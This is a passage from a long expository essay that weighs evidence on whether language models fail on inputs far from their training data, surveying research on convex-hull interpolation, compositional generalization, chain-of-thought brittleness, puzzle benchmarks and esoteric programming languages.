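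Finally, a situation may involve a concept with no precedent. A customer in 2010 asks a shopkeeper whether he takes bitcoin, and the shopkeeper can't work out the answer from what he knows about cash, cheques or cards. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs concerns unfamiliar concepts like this. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of a dinosaur picture shown to a network that must choose among the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Any category the network chooses will be wrong, because none of them is "dinosaur".

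Statisticians describe a task by the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and right answers y. This is the product of p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y | x), the right answer for each input. The horse, the film question and the 200 guests change only p(x). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) calls this "covariate shift", and calls a change in p(y | x), as with the slang word, "label shift".

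A learner with the correct rule stays accurate under covariate shift, however odd the inputs become. Under label shift, even a learner that has mastered the old data gives the wrong answer. For example, the schoolbook rule for addition works for numbers of any length, but it would go wrong if everyone started writing numbers in base 8, where 5 + 4 is 11. A person who had read only old reviews would also misjudge the car chase, so failures under label shift are not evidence that language models generalize worse than people do. They bear on premise 5, because the remedy is to learn the new usage on the spot.

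*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developers. Developers who know what a test contains can build their own understanding into the system or train it on similar tasks, so a good score is partly their achievement. Chollet also distinguishes three levels of generalization. Local generalization stays close to densely sampled data. A system with broad generalization can handle situations within one field that its developers could not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet thought that only humans and possibly other intelligent species had it. He concludes that a test of general ability should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

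### Interpolation and the convex hull

Defenders of premise 2 often say that language models can interpolate but not extrapolate. These words have a geometric definition. Treat each training example as a point whose coordinates are the numbers that describe it. The convex hull is the region that the training points enclose, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. More exactly, it contains every weighted average

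w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

of the training points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when the point lies outside.

The definition seems to suit premise 2, since a weighted average is the simplest kind of blending. But *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in high dimension almost every new point lies outside the hull. The paper relies on a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose N points, and then one more, are drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that the last point lies in the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it.

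In 100 dimensions the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or roughly ten trillion, so a new point is unlikely to fall inside the hull until the training set has about that many points. In 50 dimensions the threshold is about 670,000. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 dimensions. These figures are rough, because the theorem describes the limit for very large d, and real data do not fill a ball evenly.

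The threshold is so high because a point needs to be extreme in only one direction to lie outside the hull. If the coordinates are people's measurements, a man of unremarkable height and weight may still be heavier for his height than anyone in the training set, which puts him outside. With 100 measurements, there are so many possible combinations that nearly everyone is more extreme than the whole training set in at least one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006.

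Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs. They took a trained network that represents each image by 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers at random, and measured what share of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For ImageNet, with about a million training images, the share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Since such networks classify new images well, the researchers concluded that successful models extrapolate almost all the time.

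The result is even more extreme for text. A simple way to turn a text into coordinates is to give each position one coordinate for every possible token, then set the actual token's coordinate to 1 and the others to 0. Every text is then a corner of the space, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners, so a familiar sentence with one word changed would lie outside the hull of everything ever written.

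Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that raw coordinates hide the simple structure of the data. For instance, if the data lie along a curve, a point between two neighbours on the curve is usually off the straight line that joins them, and therefore outside their hull. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of each. Eight numbers were enough to preserve the accuracy, and sometimes four were. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

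Even there, being inside the hull did not predict accuracy well. Networks were more likely to be correct on images closer to the training images, and this link was stronger in better networks. An earlier paper, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), had also reported that all the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull, but close to it.

The hull therefore cannot support premise 2. In the coordinates that Balestriero and colleagues used, every successful model extrapolates, so the premise would be false from the start. Models do mostly interpolate in the compressed space, but the trained network produces that space, so a network that mistook the dinosaur for a horse might place it in the middle of the horses. Bonnasse-Gahot's result about closeness supports the premise better, though it comes from small image classifiers.

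Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) still use the hull definition in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, as part of their account of what language models cannot do. They had a model generate data for an unusual short-circuit experiment and compared the results with real measurements. The generated data satisfied the equation relating voltage, current and resistance to within about 10⁻¹⁶ ohms, whereas the real data missed by about 0.006 ohms, as expected from noisy instruments. The generated data were plainly unrealistic. But Kimuya and colleagues place the experiment outside the hull because standard texts rarely cover its physics, which doesn't show whether it is inside or outside.

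### The dispute over Jeremy Howard's claim

Jeremy Howard, who helped pioneer the pretraining and fine-tuning of language models, defended a version of premise 2 in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, a podcast interview from March 2026. He uses the models constantly, and a model types perhaps 90% of his code. He grants that they are good at combining things they have absorbed, and that nobody yet knows how much they can do this way. But his research often goes beyond the training data, where he sees a model go from "incredibly clever" to "worse than stupid" several times a day.

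Howard compares this to fitting a curve to data, where the curve veers off wildly outside the range of the data. For example, the values of 2ˣ at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and exactly one cubic curve passes through all four points. At x = 1.5 the cubic gives 2.81, close to the true value of 2.83, but at x = 10 it gives 176, when the true value is 1,024. A learner that tried repeated multiplication before cubics would have fitted the same four points and got 1,024. Whether a model fails far from its data therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as on the distance. The Othello network, for example, mostly predicted legal moves even on boards that no game could have produced.

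His most concrete evidence concerns copying. Anthropic had Claude use the programming language Rust to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Claude had no access to the source code of existing compilers. In the interview, Howard calls the result an interpolation between Rust programs and compilers in the training data. He says it repeated a design choice unique to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers that choice a mistake. A shared mistake is good evidence of copying, but it explains where a success came from, and Howard's larger claim is about failures.

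Critics reply that the larger claim cannot be tested. Howard counts a model as inside its training distribution even when it combines things that never occurred together in any training example. "Inside" then covers everything anyone has written, plus anything a model could make by recombining it, however abstractly. Any success can then be explained by finding its parts in the training data, and any failure by saying that the model must have gone outside the distribution. The critics want to know in advance which tasks a model will fail.

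*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* suggests calling a set of images out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition might suit an engineer monitoring a system for declining performance, but it has the same circularity, since it would reduce premise 2 to the claim that models fail in situations where they fail.

Another explanation for the sudden failures is that the model doesn't have enough information about the task or what the user wants. One critic finds that Claude does far better with a long, detailed briefing, but writing one often takes more effort than doing the job by hand. A briefing doesn't change the training data, so if it fixes the failure, the task's distance from that data can't be the whole cause. Howard's supporters could answer that the briefing brought the task back inside the distribution, but critics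 object to that kind of answer. The failures may be real even if "outside the distribution" describes them badly, and other researchers report similar experiences.

The ambiguity also affects the sceptic's argument as a whole, which works only if premises 2 and 3 are both true under the same meaning of "far". If "far" covers every combination absent from the training data, premise 3 is obviously true, but GPT-4's passages combining six skills are evidence against premise 2. If "far" covers only what no recombination could reach, premise 2 is true almost by definition, but premise 3 is much harder to defend. The horse on the motorway would not qualify, and even bitcoin might not, since one can describe it as money that exists as computer records without a bank.

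### Measuring distance before the test

To test premise 2, researchers would have to measure how far each question is from the training data before the model answers it, and predict where accuracy will drop. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticize the standard definition, which counts any difference between the training and test distributions as out-of-distribution. They distinguish four narrower meanings and offer a template for stating which kind of shift a study covers.

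Keysers and colleagues had already built a measure for new combinations. They used a set of rules to generate about 239,000 questions, mostly about films, and recorded which rules each question combined. They then divided the questions so that individual rules were about equally common in training and testing, but combinations of rules differed. If a combination *k* has frequency pₖ in training and qₖ in testing, their "compound divergence" is

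1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9.

The divergence is 0 when the frequencies match and 1 when training and testing share no combinations. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, even a few training examples reduce the divergence a lot. If the test consists entirely of one combination that makes up 1% of the training data, the divergence is 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37.

Three kinds of network, two of them transformers, learned to translate the questions into database queries. They got more than 95% right when the split was random and less than 20% at the highest divergence. Across the splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. These results could have contradicted this version of premise 2, but they supported it, at least for small networks trained from scratch in 2019.

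More recent work suggests that distance from the training data only partly explains why networks fail to generalise. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small transformers on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where phrases such as "on the plate" described only the object. They then tested the networks on sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", where the phrase describes the subject. Accuracy was about 2%, and adding 60% more sentences of the same types did not help. Adding other kinds of noun phrase, including two artificial ones, raised it to 92%, even though the tested structure was still absent from training. Moisio and colleagues note that this conflicts with the idea that compound divergence explains the difficulty. As with the random walks through Manhattan, variety in the training data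 seems to have helped the networks learn a more general rule.

Measuring distance from the training data is harder for large commercial models. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, notes that outsiders cannot inspect the training distributions of most leading models. It adds that the boundary of these distributions would be unclear anyway, because the training data are so broad and loosely structured.

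Researchers can do more when the training data are public. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) searches the data for the passages closest in meaning to a model's output, and uses human-written text as a baseline for judging the output's novelty. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares word frequencies in a test and the training data. If each word *w* makes up a share q(w) of the test and p(w) of the training data, the distance between them is −Σ q(w) log p(w). A smaller distance predicted higher accuracy on every test in the study, which supports the idea that models do better on material closer to their training data. But this measure ignores word order, so scrambling the words in every question would leave the distance unchanged.

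A fair test of premise 2 would also compare the model with people. Researchers could choose near and far questions that people find equally easy, and give the model all the background a person would have. If the model's accuracy still fell with distance, that would support the premise. To control exactly what is new to a model, researchers can train it from scratch on data they have chosen. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did this with simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so typos in the test stories were almost certainly new to the model.

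## How transformers behave on unfamiliar inputs

The cleanest tests of premise 2 use small transformers trained from scratch, although the tasks are artificial. Experiments on large commercial models are less controlled, but they use tasks closer to the situations the premise is about.

### Small models with known training data

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) describes experiments on small transformers trained on numbers instead of text. Each training sequence listed some inputs with the values of a hidden function, and the network had to predict the function's value for one more input. Learning a task this way, from examples in the input and without any change to the network's weights, is called in-context learning. When half the training functions were straight lines and half were waves,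 the network predicted new lines and new waves well. Its predictions for weighted averages of a line and a wave, which were not in the training data, were reasonable when one of the two dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially.

The network failed similarly on waves with frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, which made up only about 100 of the billion training sequences. The training waves averaged one cycle per unit, and the network could handle moderately rare frequencies. Both results fit premise 2. However, training data that contain lines and waves but never a mixture of the two provide no training signal for learning to add functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues also leave open whether their findings apply to language, where it is much less clear what would count as a separate class of functions.

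Greater variety in the training data can produce the opposite result. Suppose a shop sells eight kinds of fruit at unknown prices, and a customer has 16 slightly smudged receipts showing the amounts bought and the totals. Anyone who works out the eight prices can predict the total for any other basket. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a mathematical version of this puzzle. They varied the number of different price lists in the training data, then tested the transformers on new lists.

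A network can approach this puzzle in two ways. It can store the training lists and average them, giving most weight to those that best fit the receipts. No method does better on the training lists, but this one does badly on new lists. Alternatively, the network can calculate the prices from the receipts by ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X holds the amounts, y the totals and w the estimated prices, σ² is the variance of the smudging, and I is the identity matrix. The formula works for any price list.

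With up to about 64 training lists, the networks behaved as if they had stored them. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, they switched to predictions that closely matched ridge regression, even for lists they had never seen. Showing a network more receipts from the same lists eventually made it rely more on the stored lists if it was below this threshold, but brought it closer to ridge regression if it was above. The latter result is surprising because storing the lists would have lowered the training loss further.

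The threshold also rose slowly, from roughly 16,000 lists for eight prices to 33,000 for sixteen and 66,000 for thirty-two. If each price could take just ten values, the number of possible lists would grow from 100 million to 10³² over the same range. In this task, a network needed to see only a tiny fraction of the possible lists, which counts against premise 4 as well as premise 2. But the new price lists came from the same bell curve as the training lists, and every total was a simple weighted sum. The networks had learned to solve any problem of one type, and their training did not reward them for solving other types.

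### Chains of thought on letter puzzles

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested how reliable these chains are on unfamiliar inputs. Their models applied two kinds of operation to short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main experiment, the model applied two operations in a row to each string and wrote out the intermediate result.

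Two operations on a string can form four ordered pairs, counting repeats. Models trained on three of the pairs got 0.01% of problems right on the fourth, compared with 100% on familiar pairs. Their intermediate steps were correct, but they finished as if they were solving one of the familiar pairs. In another experiment, models trained on the two different operations in one order got every answer right when tested on the reverse order, because the order doesn't affect the final string, but every chain of steps was wrong.

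A test that scored only the answers would have counted this as perfect generalization. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that benchmark design may explain many reported successes on new combinations by models that answer directly.

Models trained only on four-letter strings also got every three- and five-letter string wrong, often adding or dropping letters and returning four-letter answers instead. Changes in format caused a more gradual decline. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter puzzles and then corrupted the wording of the questions. Accuracy fell from 100% to near zero as the noise level rose to 30%.

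Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which says that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term.

B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they share no inputs. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the model's test loss. Distributions of four-letter and five-letter strings share no inputs, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore consistent with both total failure and perfect success, so the case for a mirage depends on the experiments.

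The experiments show that writing out steps doesn't by itself guarantee that a model has learned a general rule. But a network that has seen only four-letter strings has no evidence that strings come in other lengths, and the models did better when the training data contained a range of lengths. They also learned new pairs of operations quickly after further training on about 0.015% of the unseen data, which suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed.

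### New combinations of familiar parts

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran the best-known test of new combinations. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the researchers split the data at random between training and testing, the networks got more than 99% of new commands right. In a harder version, the training data included "jump" only by itself but used other verbs in all kinds of commands. At best, the networks then got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. Lake and Baroni pointed out that a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice".

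Later methods largely solved this test. In 2022, researchers at Google gave an OpenAI code model 14 worked examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones and solving them in turn. The model got over 99% right, even on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in the examples. It got 16% with an ordinary chain of thought.

Lake and Baroni published their own solution in 2023. They trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages, each with its own meanings for a few invented words. In each language, the network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new phrases. Memorizing meanings didn't help because they changed from one language to the next, so training rewarded the network for working out how words combine. It handled new instructions about as well as human volunteers, made similar mistakes, and got more than 99% of the "jump" commands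 right. The network had improved on the kind of novelty it had practised, but it still failed when the correct action sequence was longer than those in its training data.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023) used multi-digit multiplication to test how well transformers combine simple steps. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products and several additions with carrying. Without writing out steps, GPT-4 got 59% of these problems right, and almost none with two four-digit numbers. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Correct answers were more common when the training data contained the same partial calculations. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen, rather than carrying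 out a general procedure.

Their results depended on the training method as well as the architecture. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model, to write out every step of a multiplication, and then gradually removed the steps from its training data. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps, with up to 99% accuracy. It had trained on numbers of that size, so this does not show that it could multiply longer ones. Current models with access to a programming tool can run the multiplication as code.

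In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed about 7 million short formulas built from operations such as addition, sine and square root, then trained transformers to find a formula that fits 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. They separated two kinds of novelty that most tests mix together. A formula's graph can have an unfamiliar shape, or its parts can fit together in an unfamiliar way. The transformers solved 13.1% of problems on the first try whether the graphs were familiar or not, but unfamiliar arrangements of parts reduced the success rate from 18.8% to 13.0%.

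The choice of training formulas mattered more. Networks trained on formulas that covered the widest range of graphs solved 30.5% of new problems chosen in the same way, but only about 10% of problems from two other selections. Networks trained on formulas with varied graphs and structures solved about 19% of problems from all three selections. They were more robust than specialized networks, but less accurate on the kinds of problems those networks were trained on. Larger networks did better, but each equal gain required multiplying computing power by the same factor, and the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar structures did not shrink.

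On unfamiliar selections, the problems the networks solved tended to be closer to the training data than the ones they missed. Voigt and colleagues call this "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", which is close to premise 2. But the fall from 18.8% to 13.0% is only a partial loss of ability, and the networks had to produce each formula without writing intermediate steps.

### Longer problems and the shortcut explanation

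Transformers fail on longer problems partly because of how they label each token's position. A network trained on three-digit sums has never used the position labels that longer sums require. In 2024, Hanseul Cho and colleagues gave matching labels to digits of the same place value, such as the units digits of both numbers. A one-layer transformer trained this way on sums of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers. The labels encode part of the schoolbook method for addition, so this approach helps only if someone already knows the method.

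Rewarding correct answers can also teach a network a rule that works beyond its training examples. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), small transformers learned to follow a chain of links to its end. They trained on examples that needed at most four steps, but generalized to chains that needed up to eleven.

A more general explanation is that networks learn shortcuts, which are rules that fit the training data and are simpler than the intended rule, but give wrong answers elsewhere. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognizing strings that consist of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. A learner trained on strings of up to four digits could make no mistakes by memorizing the only two that qualify, 01 and 0011, but it would then reject 000111.

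Ordinary tests do not expose shortcuts, because learning theory promises success only on inputs like those in training. If a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits *n* random examples, and the true rule takes *k* bits to write down, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

A 1,000-bit rule learned from 100,000 examples has an error rate below 0.7%, with 99% confidence. This holds even if the rule is a shortcut, but only for inputs from the same distribution as the examples.

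Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary chains of thought invite shortcuts because the model has access to everything it has written so far. For example, to compute add(square(double(2)), 1) while keeping only the last digit of each result, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. If it writes all these steps in one text, it may rely on where answers tend to appear or repeat an earlier number. A recursive model instead starts a new text for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes back only the answer.

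The researchers trained both kinds of model, each a six-layer transformer, on the same calculations. Both were nearly perfect on new problems of familiar length. The next table shows their accuracy on longer problems, where length is the number of tokens in the full calculation.

| Length, relative to the longest in training | Ordinary chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
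| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Since each answer is a single digit in this calculation, 10% is about what guessing would give.

To check that shortcuts caused the failures, Yang and colleagues planted some in the training data. In one experiment, a number deep inside each training calculation always equalled the final answer. The ordinary model scored 100% while this pattern held, but its accuracy fell to 7% when the researchers broke it, and 93% of its answers were copies of the planted number. The recursive model, which had no access to that number when it produced its answer, still got 87% right. Across six such experiments, the ordinary model's accuracy never exceeded 15% once the shortcut stopped working.

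The same explanation fits the taxi network, whose faulty map worked on ordinary trips but failed when researchers forced detours. Yang and colleagues also prove that an ordinary chain-of-thought model needs to be only modestly larger to imitate the recursive one, so the difference in the table comes from what the models learned rather than what they could represent.

Hiding irrelevant text has limits. The training data marked where each subproblem began and ended, so the model did not have to discover how to divide the work. The method also helps only when a long problem consists of familiar subproblems. The recursive model's accuracy dropped on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. Recursion seems to work by keeping every step near the training data, as a supporter of premise 2 could say. But this also means that a model can solve a problem far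 from its data without taking an unfamiliar step.

### Altered school problems and harder puzzles

For large models, the most cited evidence comes from two studies by researchers at Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 school word problems from a standard test into templates with changeable names and numbers. Many models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original problems and the new ones. Adding an irrelevant remark caused larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. With remarks like this, GPT-4o fell to 63%, and one small model lost about 65% of its score.

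This looks like another shortcut. School problems rarely contain numbers that don't matter, so using every number works well in training. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, also fell, from about 93% to 77%. Both models are now old. GPT-6 Astra has helped solve open mathematical problems, so irrelevant facts probably no longer mislead the best models so easily, although models that solve hard problems may still make odd mistakes on simple ones.

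*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models of the same type as o1-preview on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at five disks and failed completely at ten. Near the difficulty at which they failed, models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

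Critics quickly found problems with the study. Alex Lawsen, in a reply that listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author, pointed out that the longest puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. At ten tokens per move, a 13-disk puzzle would take about 82,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. He also noted that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote a correct one. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained errors.

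These objections explain only some of the failures. The solution for ten disks fits well within the output limit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11 moves. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2025 without the impossible puzzles. The model they tested solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

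The small errors that Douglas and Bricken described also add up here. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model that has learned the method would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% of the time with ten, and practically never with 15. So accumulated small errors can cause the same collapse in accuracy as unfamiliarity can.

Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant had a language model solve a 20-disk puzzle one move at a time. For each move, they made several fresh calls to the model and chose the move by vote. Each call included only the method, the current position and the previous move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the method and divided up the work, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could have done either by itself. But it does show that the earlier collapse was not caused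 by a limit on carrying out a rule over long sequences, at least when software keeps each step short and checks it.

### Obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests large models on tasks they could not have trained on much. It requires solutions to 80 ordinary programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in five languages invented mainly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck programs use only eight symbols, Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like a play. GitHub, the main public site for code, had about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare.

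The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, and every solution was to one of the 20 easiest problems. The models had each language's documentation in their input. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points, and letting the models see error messages and revise their programs up to five times helped only a little. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda, most of its attempts weren't valid programs.

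This looked like strong support for premise 2, because the problems stayed the same and only the language changed. But the languages were deliberately designed to be awkward to use, which could also explain the low scores. An early test with programming tools also seemed to confirm the failure. According to the EsoLang-Bench website, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 13.8% in Brainfuck, the highest score in any of the languages at the time.

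A few months later, the same researchers overturned most of those findings. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models a workspace where they could save files and run as many trial programs as they liked. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Across the other four languages, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting solved 99.7% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. GPT-5.4's score in Whitespace rose from 0% to 100%.

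According to their logs, the agents did this by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. The Python code kept track of which memory cell held which number, the part most prone to error by hand. Nobody had suggested this strategy. When the researchers banned it, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 had solved only five with five rounds of error messages, so the chance to experiment freely also helped.

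Weaker models either did not find the strategy or could not carry it out. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% across the four languages and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, although both scored within seven points of the best model on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test built from real Python projects. The researchers could therefore infer little about performance on unfamiliar tasks from performance on familiar ones. A written description of the strategy made almost no difference. When Sharma and colleagues instead supplied working Python tools for building Brainfuck code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems to solving 64, but Haiku solved only 7.

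Supporters of premise 2 can say that the agents succeeded by returning to Python, for which they have plenty of training data. But people also handle many unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. If premise 2 allows for this, it no longer implies that a model fails on unfamiliar problems, only that it needs a way to turn them into familiar ones.

### What breaks models and what helps

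In these experiments, how unfamiliar an input looked mattered less than whether the training data had varied in the way the test did. Networks handled new price lists after training on thousands of others, but failed on five-letter strings after training only on four-letter ones. Varied training data helped networks find a formula (Raventós and colleagues), combine new words (Lake and Baroni), and parse sentence structures absent from training (Moisio and colleagues). The most persistent failures involve longer or more deeply nested structures, especially when the model has to answer in one pass.

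Three other remedies worked without new training data similar to the test problems: splitting a problem into parts, hiding text that a part does not need, and letting the model run code. Making the model bigger helped less. Voigt and colleagues' larger networks did better overall but still did worse on unfamiliar structures than on familiar ones, and Zhao and colleagues found much the same failures in models of very different sizes.

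*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) is sceptical of many of these successes. It argues that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can match a recursive rule only up to some level of complexity, and that adding data moves this limit without removing it. For example, it cites the language model T5, which learned to parse nested phrases only to the depth its extra training data covered. The paper concludes that no finite test could distinguish such an approximation from the real rule.

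The point about finite tests is correct, but it also applies to people, who lose track of nested phrases after a few levels. The mathematical limit applies to models that answer in a single pass, and in theory writing out intermediate steps removes it. For the argument about general intelligence, it would be enough if transformers failed only in situations that people can't handle either. Whether that is true depends on the situations the world presents as much as on transformers.

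A stronger objection is that researchers usually chose the remedy after seeing the failure. They knew which kind of variety the test required, where to divide the calculation, or what the model should ignore. Nobody can know this in advance for an unforeseen situation. The coding agents are the main exception, because the strongest ones worked around the difficulty themselves by running programs, reading the results and trying again. Their success therefore counts against premise 5 at least as much as premise 2.

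## Kinds of unpredictability in the real world

According to premise 3, the world keeps producing situations very different from any data collected. Defenders of this premise often cite the world's unpredictability, which can mean at least six different things. An event may depend on pure chance, like the decay of a radioactive atom, or on a chaotic process like the weather, in which tiny differences grow until they decide the outcome. It may be very rare. The rules behind it may change, or an opponent may change tactics. Or it may be something nobody could have listed as a possibility beforehand. Each kind counts against language models in particular only if people cope with it better than the models do.

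### Chance and chaos

All anyone can know about the next toss of a fair coin is that heads and tails are equally likely. Data help estimate such probabilities. After *n* tosses, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is about 0.5/√*n*, or five percentage points after 100 tosses and half a point after 10,000. But more data don't help predict the next toss, so a network that predicts fair coin tosses can't get its average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, however long it trains.

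People often fall short of this limit. In a classic psychology experiment, one of two lights comes on at random, the left one 70% of the time, and volunteers guess which it will be. They would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed "left". Many people instead guess "left" on about 70% of the trials, which makes them right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

Chaotic processes follow fixed rules, and, as *Epicycles All The Way Down* notes, they look random only because nobody can trace every step. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements ten times as accurate would then extend the forecast by less than a week, and measurements a thousand times as accurate by about 20 days. In general, if errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), a forecast that starts with an error of δ stays within a tolerance of Δ for a time

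T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at roughly two weeks. That limit applies to people too, and some of the best forecasts now come from trained neural networks. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast, trained on about 40 years of weather records, beat the leading European physics-based system on 97% of the measures its developers compared.

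Chaos guarantees a kind of novelty, since no day's weather exactly repeats an earlier one. The weather model GenCast can still forecast new days because the atmosphere behaves as it did in the records it was trained on.

### Rare events and driverless cars

An American who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. That driver would expect to meet any particular one-in-a-million-mile event less than once, but there are so many kinds of rare event that most drivers meet a few. Nobody can practise for each kind, so the best possible driver would rely on general knowledge and slow down when unsure. More data helps, but the amount needed rises steeply as events get rarer.

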